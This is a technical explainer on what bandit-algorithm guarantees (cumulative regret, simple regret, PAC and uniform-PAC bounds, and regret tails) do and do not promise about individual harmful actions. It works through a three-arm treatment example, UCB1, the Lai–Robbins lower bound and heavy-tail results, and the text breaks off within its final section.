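# What cumulative regret, simple regret and PAC guarantees do not promise about individual harmful actions

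## Bandit problems and the three kinds of guarantee

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error. In each round, a learner picks one action, or arm, from a fixed set and receives a reward. It does not know beforehand how good any arm is, and it sees only the reward of the arm it picked. Statisticians and computer scientists express how well a learner can do under these conditions as guarantees, which are bounds on how much the learner loses by not knowing the best arm from the start.

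Bandit theory mostly uses three kinds of guarantee. A bound on cumulative regret limits the total loss over all rounds. A bound on simple regret limits the loss from one final choice made after a trial phase. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee holds with high probability and only up to a tolerance. A learner can satisfy any of these and still take harmful actions along the way, and how many it can take depends on easily missed details of the definitions.

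Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* traces the study of bandit problems to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who thought it cruel to run a medical trial without changing who gets which drug as the evidence comes in. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush were studying how mice learn to turn left or right in a T-shaped maze. For human subjects, they used a machine with two levers, each with its own unknown distribution of payoffs. It became known as the "two-armed bandit" because a slot machine is called a one-armed bandit. Technology companies now use bandit algorithms to place adverts, set prices and recommend news. Clinical trials have mostly remained a motivating example, and Lattimore and Szepesvári could not point to one that had used a bandit algorithm.

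In their opening example, someone has pulled each of two levers five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever paid $10 twice and otherwise nothing, an average of $4, and the right one paid $10 once, an average of $2. Exploiting means staying with the left lever because it looks better. Exploring means trying the right one again in case its low payout was bad luck. Either choice wastes pulls if the chosen lever is the worse one, and five pulls of each are far too few to tell which is worse.

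### Three arms

In the basic version, the stochastic bandit, each arm i has a probability distribution of rewards with mean μ(i), and each pull draws a reward independently from it. The distributions do not change over time or in response to the learner's pulls.

Three arms will do for an example:

- **Arm S** succeeds with probability 0.6. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0, so its mean is 0.6.
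- **Arm W** succeeds with probability 0.1, with the same rewards, so its mean is 0.1.
- **Arm R** pays 0.7 each time, except that once in 10,000 times on average it costs 10,000. Its true mean is about −0.30.

If each round is a patient and a reward of 1 is a cure, then S is a decent treatment and W is a poor one. R is better than S for nearly every patient, but in about one in ten thousand it causes harm as large as the benefit of ten thousand cures.

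The gap of an arm is the amount by which its mean falls short of the best mean:

Δ(i) = μ_best − μ(i)

S is the best arm, so its gap is 0. The gap of W is 0.5 and the gap of R is about 0.90. We ask what each guarantee implies about the rounds on which the learner chooses W or R.

### Cumulative regret

Suppose the learner picks arm A(t) in round t, and let T be the horizon, the number of rounds that count towards its score. The cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps of the arms it picked:

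Reg(T) = Δ(A(1)) + Δ(A(2)) + … + Δ(A(T))

Every round up to the horizon counts, each by the gap of its arm. Grouping the rounds by arm gives an equivalent formula that most proofs start from. With N(i) for the number of times the learner picked arm i,

Reg(T) = Σ Δ(i) · N(i), summed over all the arms.

If a learner chooses S in 90 of 100 rounds, W in 8 and R in 2, its cumulative regret is 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.90 = 5.8. The rewards it actually received do not affect this figure. A round on which S fails adds nothing, because S was the right choice, and a round on R adds 0.90 whether R gave its usual reward of 0.7 or a loss of 10,000.

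The numbers N(i) depend on luck, because the learner reacts to the rewards it happens to see. The expected regret averages over that luck:

E[Reg(T)] = Σ Δ(i) · E[N(i)]

Expected regret covers the same rounds but averages over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. Terminology varies. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call this average the pseudo-regret and reserve "expected regret" for a harder comparison, with the arm that had the highest total reward on the actual draws. They use the pseudo-regret when the distributions are fixed, arguing that the natural comparison is with the arm that has the highest mean reward, not the one that happened to do best.

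There is also a high-probability version, which puts a ceiling on the regret of nearly every run instead of on the average. For some bound F,

P( Reg(T) > F(T, log(1/δ)) ) ≤ δ

This too scores every round up to T, in all but a fraction δ of runs. In that remaining fraction it sets no limit.

Theorists usually want a learner to have sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per round, Reg(T)/T, goes to zero as T grows. The total loss may keep growing, and a bound on it does not determine how the loss is spread across the rounds.

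### Guarantees about a final choice

Sometimes the trial rounds are only a means to an end. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, separate exploration from evaluation: the learner tries arms for a number of rounds and then recommends one arm, J. Its simple regret is the gap of that arm,

simple regret = Δ(J)

which scores one choice, after the trials are over, and none of the trial rounds themselves. In the run of 100 rounds above, the simple regret is 0 if the learner ends by recommending S. It would also be 0 if the learner had spent 98 of those rounds on R.

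Bubeck and colleagues use two examples to explain when simple regret is a sensible measure. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the patients in the trial are themselves the people who need a cure, so cumulative regret is what matters. A cosmetics company tests several formulas for a cream before selling one, and it wants the regret of the product it sells to be small; the regret during the test is, in their word, "irrelevant". Ignoring that regret is reasonable in their hypothetical test, which measures skin moisturisation, but whether it is reasonable in other tests depends on the worst that a formula can do to the people who try it.

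Best-arm identification asks for more certainty about the same final choice. The learner must name an arm that is exactly optimal, with probability at least 1 − δ. This standard treats a near miss and a disaster alike, since both are simply wrong, and it becomes very expensive to meet when two arms are almost equally good. (ε, δ)-PAC identification relaxes it by a tolerance ε. In the form that Lattimore and Szepesvári give, the condition is

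P( Δ(J) ≥ ε ) ≤ δ

The learner decides when to stop, and researchers study how few trials it needs. Both standards again apply only to the recommended arm. The number of trials matters here, but a pull of R counts as one trial, just as a pull of S does.

With ε = 0.1, S is the only acceptable answer in the example. With ε = 0.6, W is also acceptable, because its gap of 0.5 is within the tolerance. With δ = 0.05, the learner may give an unacceptable answer in up to one run out of twenty, and the condition treats R the same as any other unacceptable answer.

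### Guarantees that count mistakes

The letters PAC also stand for something rather different, a limit on the number of bad rounds in the whole life of the learner. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, define it for reinforcement learning, where the learner acts in episodes of several steps and each action can change the situation it faces next. A bandit round is the simplest case, an episode of a single step. Write Δ_k for the amount by which the learner's behaviour in episode k falls short of the best possible on average, and let

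N_ε = the number of episodes k with Δ_k > ε

A PAC mistake bound is then a promise of the form

P( N_ε > F(1/ε, log(1/δ)) ) ≤ δ

where F is a polynomial that may also depend on the size of the problem. The number of episodes does not appear in F. That makes the promise stronger in one respect than a regret bound, which can rise as the horizon rises: this count covers all the rounds there will ever be, and it is finite.

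In another respect it is cruder, because it scores every round only as a pass or a fail. At ε = 0.1, a round on W and a round on R each count as one mistake, although R's gap is nearly twice W's. At ε = 0.6, a round on W is not a mistake, so a learner that chose W in every round would make no mistakes.

Dann and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, uniform-PAC, to close that second hole. It asks for one polynomial F that works at every tolerance at once:

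P( for some ε > 0, N_ε > F(1/ε, log(1/δ)) ) ≤ δ

Uniform-PAC counts mistakes at every tolerance. A learner that meets this standard cannot keep choosing W for ever, except in the unlucky fraction δ of runs, because choosing W is a mistake at a tolerance of, say, 0.4, and the number of such mistakes is limited. The standard does not limit when mistakes happen. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learner that meets it could still make a very bad choice at some extremely late round.

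### UCB1 and the correction of overrated arms

Definitions alone do not show why a competent learner would choose W in the first place. For that it helps to look at an actual algorithm. The standard one is UCB1 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound"), which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed for rewards between 0 and 1. It first tries each arm once. After that, in every round, it computes an index for each arm,

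index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds played so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried this arm. Then it picks the arm with the highest index.

The second term, the confidence width, allows for bad luck. It is large for an arm with few trials and shrinks with each further trial. Its form comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average of n trials exceeds the true mean by w or more with probability at most exp(−2nw²). Setting w to √(2 ln t / n) makes this limit t⁻⁴, which is one in ten thousand at t = 10. The same limit holds for an average that is too low by w or more. The index is therefore almost always at least as high as the arm's true mean, so the learner deliberately acts on an optimistic estimate of every arm. This principle is called "optimism in the face of uncertainty".

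In this example, which leaves out R for now, UCB1 starts unluckily with the other two arms. S fails on its first trial, while W succeeds on its first and fails on every later one.

| Rounds played | Average of S | Index of S | Average of W | Index of W | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.18 | 1 | 2.18 | W |
| 3 | 0 | 1.48 | 0.50 | 1.55 | W |
| 4 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.29 | S |

After two rounds, W looks perfect and S looks useless. The learner tries W twice more, then goes back to S on the fifth round. Each failure of W lowers its average and narrows its width, while the index of S rises without any trial because ln t grows.

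The argument behind the table is general. Suppose the learner picks some arm i, and suppose that the averages of i and of the best arm are both within their widths of the truth. The index of i must be at least as high as that of the best arm, or the learner would have picked the best arm instead, and the index of the best arm is at least μ_best. The index of i, on the other side, is at most μ(i) plus twice its width w. Together these give

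Δ(i) ≤ 2w

An arm with a large gap can therefore be chosen only while its width is still large. Each trial narrows the width, so an overrated arm stops being chosen after enough trials. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states this as a property of optimistic choice: the shortfall never exceeds the width of the confidence interval. This limits the shortfall in every round while the intervals hold, but the limit is uninformative at the start. After two rounds 2w is about 2.35, and two arms with rewards between 0 and 1 can never be more than 1 apart.

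Overrating an arm is easier to correct than underrating it. A learner that used averages alone, with no confidence width, would never recover from the start in the table. W's one early success keeps its average above zero however often it fails afterwards, while S's average stays at zero. The learner therefore never tries S again and can't discover that it has underrated it. UCB1 avoids this by erring towards overrating arms, since trying an overrated arm reveals the mistake.

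But the learner corrects its overestimate by taking the overrated action. W lost its lead by failing twice, which in the medical reading means that the treatment failed for two patients. In this model, nothing else could have brought W's index below that of S so soon, because a pull of S gives information only about S. Lattimore and Szepesvári list this as one of the conditions under which optimism is reliable, and they also note that no reasonable algorithm can avoid playing each arm once. The correction is not permanent either, because ln t keeps growing and W's index slowly rises again whenever the learner isn't playing W.

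The theorem that Auer and colleagues proved does not cover arm R, because R's losses go far beyond the range from 0 to 1, but the mechanism would still run on it. R returns 0.7 on trial after trial, so its observed average stays above S's 0.6 until a trial with a loss of 10,000 corrects the estimate.

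## How many bad rounds a small cumulative regret allows

Very different histories can add up to the same cumulative regret. A learner can reach a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds by choosing W in 2,000 rounds and S in all the others, or by always choosing another arm that succeeds with probability 0.599, slightly less often than S. If each cure counts as 1, either history means 1,000 fewer cures on average. But in the first, 2,000 patients had a 10 per cent chance of a cure instead of 60 per cent, while in the second each patient's chance was only a tenth of a percentage point lower than it could have been. Dann and colleagues raise this as an objection to using regret in drug treatment, where rare severe complications and frequent minor side effects call for different responses.

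### A million rounds with S and W

Dividing a regret bound by an arm's gap gives the most rounds on that arm that the bound permits. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that when rewards are known only to lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm called MOSS achieves expected regret of order √(KT), where K is the number of arms, and that no algorithm can achieve a better order. If the constant factor is 1, two arms and a million rounds give a regret bound of about 1,414, or 0.0014 per round. Despite this small average loss, the bound permits about 2,800 rounds on W.

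The budget is this large because it has to cover harder problems than S against W. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, describe the standard hard case, in which two arms have success probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 + ε, and the proof chooses ε to suit T and K. A learner needs a very long time to tell such arms apart, but each mistake adds little regret. The bound also allows a learner to use up the same budget by choosing W, which adds 0.5 to the regret each round.

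UCB1 has a tighter bound, which depends on the gap. Solving the condition Δ ≤ 2w, with w = √(2 ln t / n), for the number of trials gives n ≤ 8 ln t / Δ². Beyond that many trials, UCB1 picks the arm only if one of the averages has strayed outside its width. Auer and colleagues add up the chances of this. In round t there are at most t² combinations of trial counts for the two arms, and each goes wrong with probability at most 2t⁻⁴. The sum of 2/t² over all rounds is π²/3, or about 3.3. With one more play for rounding up, the bound is

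E[N(i)] ≤ 8 ln T / Δ(i)² + 1 + π²/3

For W and a million rounds, this comes to about 446 plays, nearly all from the first term. The real figure is lower. *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (Boone, 2023) shows that with two success-or-failure arms, UCB plays the worse arm about 2 ln t / Δ² times in the long run, which for W is about 110 plays in a million rounds.

### Bad rounds that never end

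An algorithm that plays W in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and S in all other rounds, plays W 20 times in a million rounds, for a regret of 10. Each doubling of the horizon adds one more bad round, so the regret grows logarithmically with T, like UCB1's, though it is much smaller than UCB1's. But the algorithm never stops playing W. It plays W for the twentieth time in round 524,288, after more than half a million results, and again in round 1,048,576.

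Bad rounds can be sparser than this. Dann and colleagues give a general construction in which an algorithm plays the bad option only when a chosen function passes another multiple of the gap. The function can grow as slowly as we like, provided it grows without limit. Regret then stays within the bound set by the function, but the mistakes never stop. If the algorithm plays W in rounds 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, each the square of the one before, it has five bad rounds in the first million, and the sixth comes after more than four billion rounds.

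These algorithms don't learn, because their design assumes from the start that W is the worse arm. If the two arms were swapped, the powers-of-two algorithm would choose wrongly in almost every round. A learning algorithm can follow a similar schedule, though, and one of the earliest did. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) describes this rule, which Robbins had proposed in 1952. Each of two arms has its own preset rounds, spaced ever further apart, in which the algorithm plays it regardless of the results so far. For example, these could be rounds 1, 4, 16 and so on for one arm and 2, 8, 32 and so on for the other. In all other rounds, the algorithm plays the arm with the higher average.

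The average reward under this rule approaches that of the best arm, because the forced trials eventually correct any unlucky start. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024), the rule became a prototype for what control engineers call "certainty equivalence control with forcing". Its bad rounds never end either, but here they are the learner's only protection against having misjudged an arm.

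### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Lai and Robbins proved that some bad rounds are unavoidable for any learner that does well on every problem of a given kind. The condition they needed now goes by the name of consistency. In the form that Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, give, an algorithm is consistent if, for every problem in the class, every worse arm i and every power a > 0,

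E[N(i)] / Tᵃ → 0 as T grows

The number of plays of a worse arm must therefore grow more slowly than any positive power of T, such as its square root or tenth root. (Lai and Robbins used "consistent" for a weaker condition, that the average reward approaches the best mean.) The condition excludes algorithms that do well on one problem by ignoring the others. "Always play S" has no regret in our example, but it fails the condition because its regret grows in proportion to T whenever S is the worse arm. The powers-of-two algorithm fails for the same reason.

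The bound also uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how quickly results from one distribution tell it apart from another. For two arms that succeed with probabilities p and q, it is

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a learner wants to know whether W's success rate is 0.1 or 0.6. A failure is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely if the rate is 0.1, so it adds ln 2.25, about 0.81, to the evidence for 0.1. A success is six times as likely if the rate is 0.6, so it subtracts ln 6, about 1.79. If the true rate is 0.1, a trial fails with probability 0.9, and the evidence for 0.1 grows by an average of kl(0.1, 0.6), about 0.55, per trial.

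The Lai–Robbins theorem states that under any consistent algorithm, and for each worse arm i,

lim inf E[N(i)] / ln T ≥ 1 / kl(μ(i), μ_best)

In the long run, the learner must play arm i at least about ln T / kl times. For W and a million rounds, the leading term is 13.8 / 0.55, or about 25 plays. At 0.55 each, 25 plays bring the evidence up to about ln T, which corresponds to odds of a million to one. A learner facing a million rounds needs roughly that much evidence before it can neglect an arm.

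The proof compares the real problem with one that the learner could easily mistake for it. Suppose that a learner tries W ten times, sees one success, and drops it for good. If W's true rate is 0.1, dropping it is sensible. Now suppose that the true rate is 0.61, just above that of S. The learner would still see exactly one success in ten tries in about one run in 800. In those runs it plays S, now the worse arm, almost a million times. Averaged over all runs, that is more than 1,200 mistakes per run, and this average grows in proportion to the horizon, so the learner is not consistent.

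In the general argument, the second problem differs from the first only in that W is slightly better than S. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this second problem the modified bandit. Because only W's results have different probabilities in the two problems, a typical run with n plays of W is less likely in the modified problem by a factor of about exp(−n · kl). This step is called the "change of measure".

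Suppose that, in the real problem, the learner often plays W fewer than (1 − c) ln T / kl times, for some small c > 0. Such runs are less likely in the modified problem by a factor of at most about T^(1−c), and each contains nearly T mistakes there. The expected number of mistakes in the modified problem would therefore be at least of order T^c. A consistent learner cannot make that many, so the probability of so few plays in the real problem must go to zero as T grows.

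The table sets the different counts for W side by side.

| Horizon | Permitted by a regret of √(KT) | Permitted by the UCB1 bound | Played by the powers-of-two algorithm | Leading term of the Lai–Robbins bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89 | 225 | 10 | 13 |
| 1 million | 2,828 | 446 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 billion | 89,443 | 667 | 30 | 38 |

The last column is not a strict minimum at these horizons, because the theorem concerns the limit of large T. Garivier and colleagues show that the corrections to it stay large for a very long time, and that some algorithms have regret far below the "lower bound" on any horizon an experiment can reach. Boone proves that a much weaker requirement than consistency forces bad rounds to continue forever: an algorithm whose expected regret is sublinear on every problem plays every arm infinitely often with probability 1. It follows, as Dann and colleagues show,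 that no such algorithm can also have a PAC mistake bound for small ε. The ten-trial learner illustrates why such an algorithm can't stop trying any arm. If the learner stopped its trials after a hundred or a thousand instead of ten, the fatal error would be rarer, but it would still have a fixed probability and cause regret that grows with T.

### What prior knowledge changes

The bound depends heavily on what the learner knows beforehand. Garivier and colleagues reduce the proof to a single inequality, whose main part is the sum, over all arms, of the expected number of plays of each arm times the KL divergence between its distributions in the real and modified problems. This sum has to reach a certain size before the learner can tell the problems apart. Since S has the same distribution in both, its divergence is zero, so plays of S add nothing to the sum and all the evidence has to come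 from plays of W.

If the arms were linked, so that W could not be better than 0.6 unless S were different too, plays of S would also give evidence about W. A pharmacologist who knows that two drugs act through the same mechanism knows of such a link. Without this knowledge, the learner can find out that W harms patients only by giving it to them.

Knowing the range of possible results can also help. The lower bound does not apply to an arm if no distribution the model allows for it would make it the best. If it were certain that no treatment for the disease could cure more than 60 per cent of patients, checking whether W beats S would gain nothing. Garivier and colleagues also cite results showing that a learner that knows the mean of the best arm, but not which arm it is, can keep its total regret bounded for ever, because it can recognise S from S's own results. In the usual bandit problem,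 the learner has no such information.

### When the bad rounds fall

Neither the upper nor the lower bound determines when the bad rounds happen, but many come early. Garivier and colleagues prove that regret grows almost linearly at first, while the learner plays all the arms about equally often because it can't yet tell them apart. Regret grows logarithmically only in a final phase, which they say learners may often not reach in applications, especially with many arms.

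Boone looks at the other end of the run, where the learner has long since identified the best arm and only checks the others now and then. His measure, the sliding regret, is the loss over a window of M consecutive rounds as the window moves off to infinity:

sliding regret = lim sup Δ(A(t+1)) + … + Δ(A(t+M)), as t → ∞

This is the largest loss that keeps recurring in windows of M rounds, however late one looks. For S and W, it lies between 0.5, when late bad rounds are so far apart that no window contains two, and 0.5 × M, when W sometimes fills a whole window. It cannot be zero for an algorithm with sublinear expected regret on every problem, because such an algorithm never stops playing W.

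UCB and the other standard index policies, which differ from UCB only in how they compute the index, have the worst possible value. For any number of rounds, whether ten or a hundred, a run of UCB will with probability 1 play the worse arm that many times in a row, and will do so infinitely often. Thompson sampling, a randomised method that goes back to Thompson's 1933 article, has the best possible value. In each round it draws a plausible success rate for each arm, given the results so far, and plays the arm with the highest draw. For any fixed window length, after some point no window of that length contains more than one bad round.

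The bunching comes from the way UCB's index changes. Late in a run of a million rounds, UCB has played W about 110 times, and W's index is almost equal to S's. Eventually W's index rises above S's and UCB tries W. A failure lowers W's index by about 0.003, which is enough to make UCB return to S. A success raises it by about 0.006, and UCB then gives W to at least the next two patients, even if the first of them isn't cured. Thompson sampling's chance of picking W in round t is roughly 1/t, and one recent success hardly changes that.

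The bunching is worse for some pairs of arms than for others. W fails so often that, by the random-walk formula in Boone's paper, UCB's late visits to it last only about 1.3 rounds on average, and long visits are extremely rare. If the worse arm succeeds with probability 0.8 and the better one with 0.9, at least one late visit in ten lasts ten rounds or more. So the bunching is worst where each bad round does the least harm. Even so, Boone calls it unfair to give several patients in a row a drug that the data already show to be worse. He adds that a patient who knew the clinic had just started on the bad drug could exploit the pattern by waiting until it switched back.

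Bad rounds still occur even when they are spread out. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends this line of work to problems in which each action can change the situation the learner faces next. Its new rule for when to reconsider the current plan shortens the stretches of poor play. The paper still calls such stretches "generally inevitable", because the learner has to make sure that actions that seem bad really are bad.

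### A different person in each round

A gambler who plays all million rounds can offset the bad ones with about 600,000 wins, so only the total matters. Lai and Robbins thought "a more worthy setting" for the problem was a clinical trial with a long sequence of patients, where each round treats a different person. Under the powers-of-two algorithm, patient 524,288 gets W and has a one-in-ten chance of a cure. The patients just before and after have a six-in-ten chance, but their cures do not compensate the patient who got W.

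The average is a reasonable measure for a patient who is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, because that patient's expected loss is the regret divided by T. With 25 plays of W in a million rounds, that is about one chance in 80,000 of missing a cure, and every patient except the first benefits from what the learner found out on earlier ones. But patients don't arrive in random order. The first ones get S or W nearly at random, and a preset schedule determines which of the later ones get W.

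By the long-run formulas, UCB's 110 or so plays of W would result in about 55 missed cures in a million rounds, and Thompson sampling's 25 plays would result in about 12. The regret does not depend on which patients miss a cure.

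## Expected regret and the rare run that goes badly

Suppose one learner plays W once more than necessary in every run of a million rounds. Another avoids this extra play but has a one-in-a-million chance of playing W in every round of a run. Each fault adds 0.5 to the expected regret, because a loss of 500,000 with a probability of one in a million also averages 0.5. A hospital that uses the second learner gets only one run, so it has no good runs to offset a bad one. If its run is the bad one, about 500,000 patients miss a cure.

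### A tail that falls like 1/x

A small expected regret limits how likely such runs can be. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and has mean m exceeds x with probability at most m/x. So if expected regret grows like ln T, the probability that regret exceeds a fixed fraction of T is at most of order (ln T)/T. This is only an upper bound, and the real probability could be far smaller.

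Fan and Glynn prove that it often isn't. They call an algorithm "optimized" if its expected plays of each worse arm match the Lai–Robbins bound, including the constant. Thompson sampling qualifies, and so does KL-UCB, a version of UCB that builds its confidence intervals from the KL divergence. For any optimized algorithm and many kinds of reward distribution,

P( Reg(T) > x ) ≈ 1/x

for every x from a small power of T up to a constant times T. The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that tends to 1, so the formula gives the right power of x but leaves slower-growing factors open. Roughly, then, one run in ten thousand has a regret above 10,000.

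Ordinary runs don't reveal this. Suppose the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the two arms have the same means as S and W, 0.6 and 0.1. The long-run formulas that Fan and Glynn report give a typical regret of about 55 after a million rounds, give or take 21. If the bell curve that fits these typical runs described all runs, a regret of 10,000 would be more than 400 standard deviations above the mean.

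### How the learner loses the best arm

With normal rewards of standard deviation 1, KL-UCB has the same index as UCB1, which is the arm's average plus √(2 ln t / n). Suppose the best arm's first result is −4. Its index is −4 + √(2 ln t), while the other arm, after many plays, has an index just above 0.1. The learner does not go back to the best arm until √(2 ln t) exceeds 4.1, which takes more than 4,000 rounds. If the first result is −5, it takes more than 400,000.

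In general, if the first result is z below the other arm's mean, the neglect lasts until about round exp(z²/2). The chance of a normal result that low is roughly exp(−z²/2), if we ignore the gap between the arms, which matters less on the theorem's logarithmic scale as z grows. So the chance that the neglect lasts until round t is about 1/t.

Several moderately poor results can have the same effect as one terrible result. An optimized learner tries an arm that looks worse only about a constant multiple of ln T times, and the chance that all of those trials give misleadingly poor results is a power of 1/T. Overrating W for the whole run is much less likely, because it would take a number of lucky results proportional to T, and the chance of that falls exponentially in T. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with very large regret, the averages of the worse arms are almost always close to their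 true means. In such a run, the learner estimates W very accurately but underestimates S, which it rarely tries.

With more than two arms, the learner in a run that goes badly usually gets stuck on the second best. To spend a long time on the third best, it has to misjudge both of the better arms, and for normal rewards the chance of this falls like 1/x². This offers some protection if the most harmful arm is far down the ranking, but none with only S and W, because the second-best arm is then also the worst.

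The exact 1/x also requires that a sufficiently poor result be about as surprising from the second-best arm as from the best one. This is true of normal rewards but not of arms that only succeed or fail, where nothing worse than a failure can happen. For KL-UCB with two such arms, the tail falls like x to the power −κ, where

κ = ln(1 − μ_best) / ln(1 − μ_second)

The exponent is about 8.7 for the original S and W, so a long neglect of S is extremely unlikely. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.59 it is 1.03, which makes the tail almost as heavy as 1/x. With success-or-failure rewards, the tail is heaviest when the two arms are nearly equal and each bad round adds little regret. With normal rewards, the exponent is the same for every gap, so the tail is just as heavy when each bad round adds a lot of regret.

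In practice the form of the rewards is often unknown. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend KL-UCB to much broader classes of rewards, including all distributions on a known bounded interval. They prove that, for these classes, the chance of playing the second-best arm more than x times falls at least about as fast as 1/x. For bounded rewards in general, Fan and Glynn's lower bound does not match this upper bound, so it remains open whether the chance falls faster than 1/x. Panda and Agrawal do find the exact power of x when the rewards can take only a known, finite set of values.

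### Squared losses and wrong noise models

Someone who minds one large loss more than many small ones might try to minimise the average of the squared regret, or of some other power p above 1. Fan and Glynn show that when the tail of the regret distribution falls like 1/x, this average grows at least roughly like T^(p−1), because a regret proportional to T has a probability of about 1/T and its p-th power is proportional to T^p. For p = 2, the average squared regret grows about as fast as T. After a million rounds, its square root is of order 1,000, although a typical run loses about 55.

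The tail gets heavier still if the algorithm assumes too little noise. Suppose KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with variance σ², but the true variance is σ₀². The neglect that follows a poor first result lasts just as long as before, but such a result is now more likely, and the tail falls only like x to the power −σ²/σ₀². If σ₀² is the larger of the two, the rare runs dominate the average, and the expected number of bad plays grows at least about as fast as

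T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²)

If the true variance is twice the assumed variance, regret grows as √T. If it is ten times the assumed variance, regret grows as T^0.9, which is close to linear. If it is only 10 per cent higher, regret grows as T^0.09, which at a million rounds is about 3.5, while ln T is 13.8. Any underestimate makes regret eventually outgrow a logarithm, but only a large one brings it near linear growth.

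Results that depend on one another have a similar effect, even if the algorithm assumes the correct variance. Fan and Glynn consider a best arm that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a second-best arm that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The power is −1.34 if the results are independent. It becomes −0.58 if the best arm succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time after a success but only 50 per cent of the time after a failure. The best arm's failures then come in clusters, and a cluster at the start is enough to make the algorithm stop choosing it.

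### What a lighter tail costs

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. Their modified KL-UCB divides the KL divergence by 1 + b, which for normal rewards widens every confidence interval by a factor of √(1 + b). The learner then plays each worse arm 1 + b times as often, and the tail of the regret distribution falls at least as fast as x^−(1+b). They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a tail this light on every problem with less exploration.

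In the example with normal rewards, setting b = 1 raises the plays of W in an ordinary run from about 110 to about 221, which adds 55 to the regret. It also lowers the chance of losing most of the run from the order of one in a million to one in a million million. Expected regret still rises overall, because a loss of 500,000 at one in a million added only 0.5 to the average. The change makes sense for someone who would accept far more than 0.5 in added expected regret to avoid a disastrous run, or who doubts the noise model. With b = 1, expected regret stays logarithmic even if the true variance is twice the assumed one.

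In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) prove that no consistent algorithm can make the chance of a disastrous run fall exponentially in any power of T. The chance of misjudging an arm falls roughly exponentially with the number of times it is tried, and a consistent learner tries a poor-looking arm too few times. Exponential decline becomes possible if we require only that the worst-case expected regret stay near √T. Their algorithm does this with a confidence width proportional to √(T ln T)/n after n trials of an arm, which is very wide at first but shrinks faster than the usual one. The chance of losing a fixed share of the rounds then falls like exp(−c√T) for some constant c, and they prove that no algorithm with near-optimal worst-case regret can improve on this order.

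The table compares the three designs for the example with normal rewards. The last row is for the version that tries the arms in turn and drops an arm when its interval lies entirely below another's. It uses the smallest constant for which the theorem bounds expected regret.

| Design | Plays of W in an ordinary run of a million rounds | Chance of losing a large share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized KL-UCB | about 110 | about 1/T |
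| KL-UCB with b = 1 | about 221 | about 1/T² |
| Wide early intervals | about 30,000 | exp(−c√T) |

Some designs fall between the last two rows. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, work out the best tail for each level of expected regret. If the learner's expected regret may be about T^β on any fixed problem, the chance of a much larger loss can fall like exp(−T^β), apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. This requires knowing the horizon T in advance. A learner that doesn't know it can't fit its early exploration to the length of the run, and the lowest achievable chance of a loss above x is then about exp(−x^β), which is larger for every x below T.

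The same choice arises in reinforcement learning. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) bounds the probability that regret exceeds any given level for learners that act in episodes. Its algorithms have a setting that makes large losses rarer by exploring more in ordinary runs.

### When the number of plays varies from run to run

Two runs can have the same regret but very different effects on people. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (Chen and Lu, 2026) simulates Thompson sampling choosing 5,000 times between two arms that each succeed half the time. Over 20,000 repetitions, the first arm was played anywhere from almost never to almost all 5,000 times, and regret was zero every time. If the arms were treatments with equal cure rates, and one had a side effect that the reward left out, anywhere from a handful of patients to nearly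 all of them could have been exposed to it.

Chen and Lu measure this by the allocation variability, the largest standard deviation of any arm's number of plays. They prove that, for any algorithm with sublinear worst-case regret,

worst-case regret × worst-case allocation variability ≥ c · T^(3/2)

for some constant c > 0, once T is large. An algorithm with the best possible order of regret, √T, must therefore have a variability of order T on some problems, which is as large as it can get.

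By symmetry, two equal arms each get half the plays on average. To keep regret low, the learner has to play an arm much less often if it is even slightly worse. But after n plays it cannot detect differences much smaller than 1/√n, so in many runs with equal arms it treats one as worse and plays it much less often. Reducing this variability in the number of plays to order T^(3/4) raises the worst-case regret from order √T to at least order T^(3/4), or from about 1,000 to about 32,000 at a million rounds if we ignore constants. The learner can reduce the variability to zero only by not learning which arm is better, for example by alternating between them.

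### High-probability bounds and the runs they leave out

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) points out that a bound on expected regret does not show how closely the regret of individual runs clusters around the average. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) notes that an algorithm whose results vary too much may be unacceptable in practice even if its expected regret is minimal. A high-probability bound limits the regret of all but a fraction δ of runs.

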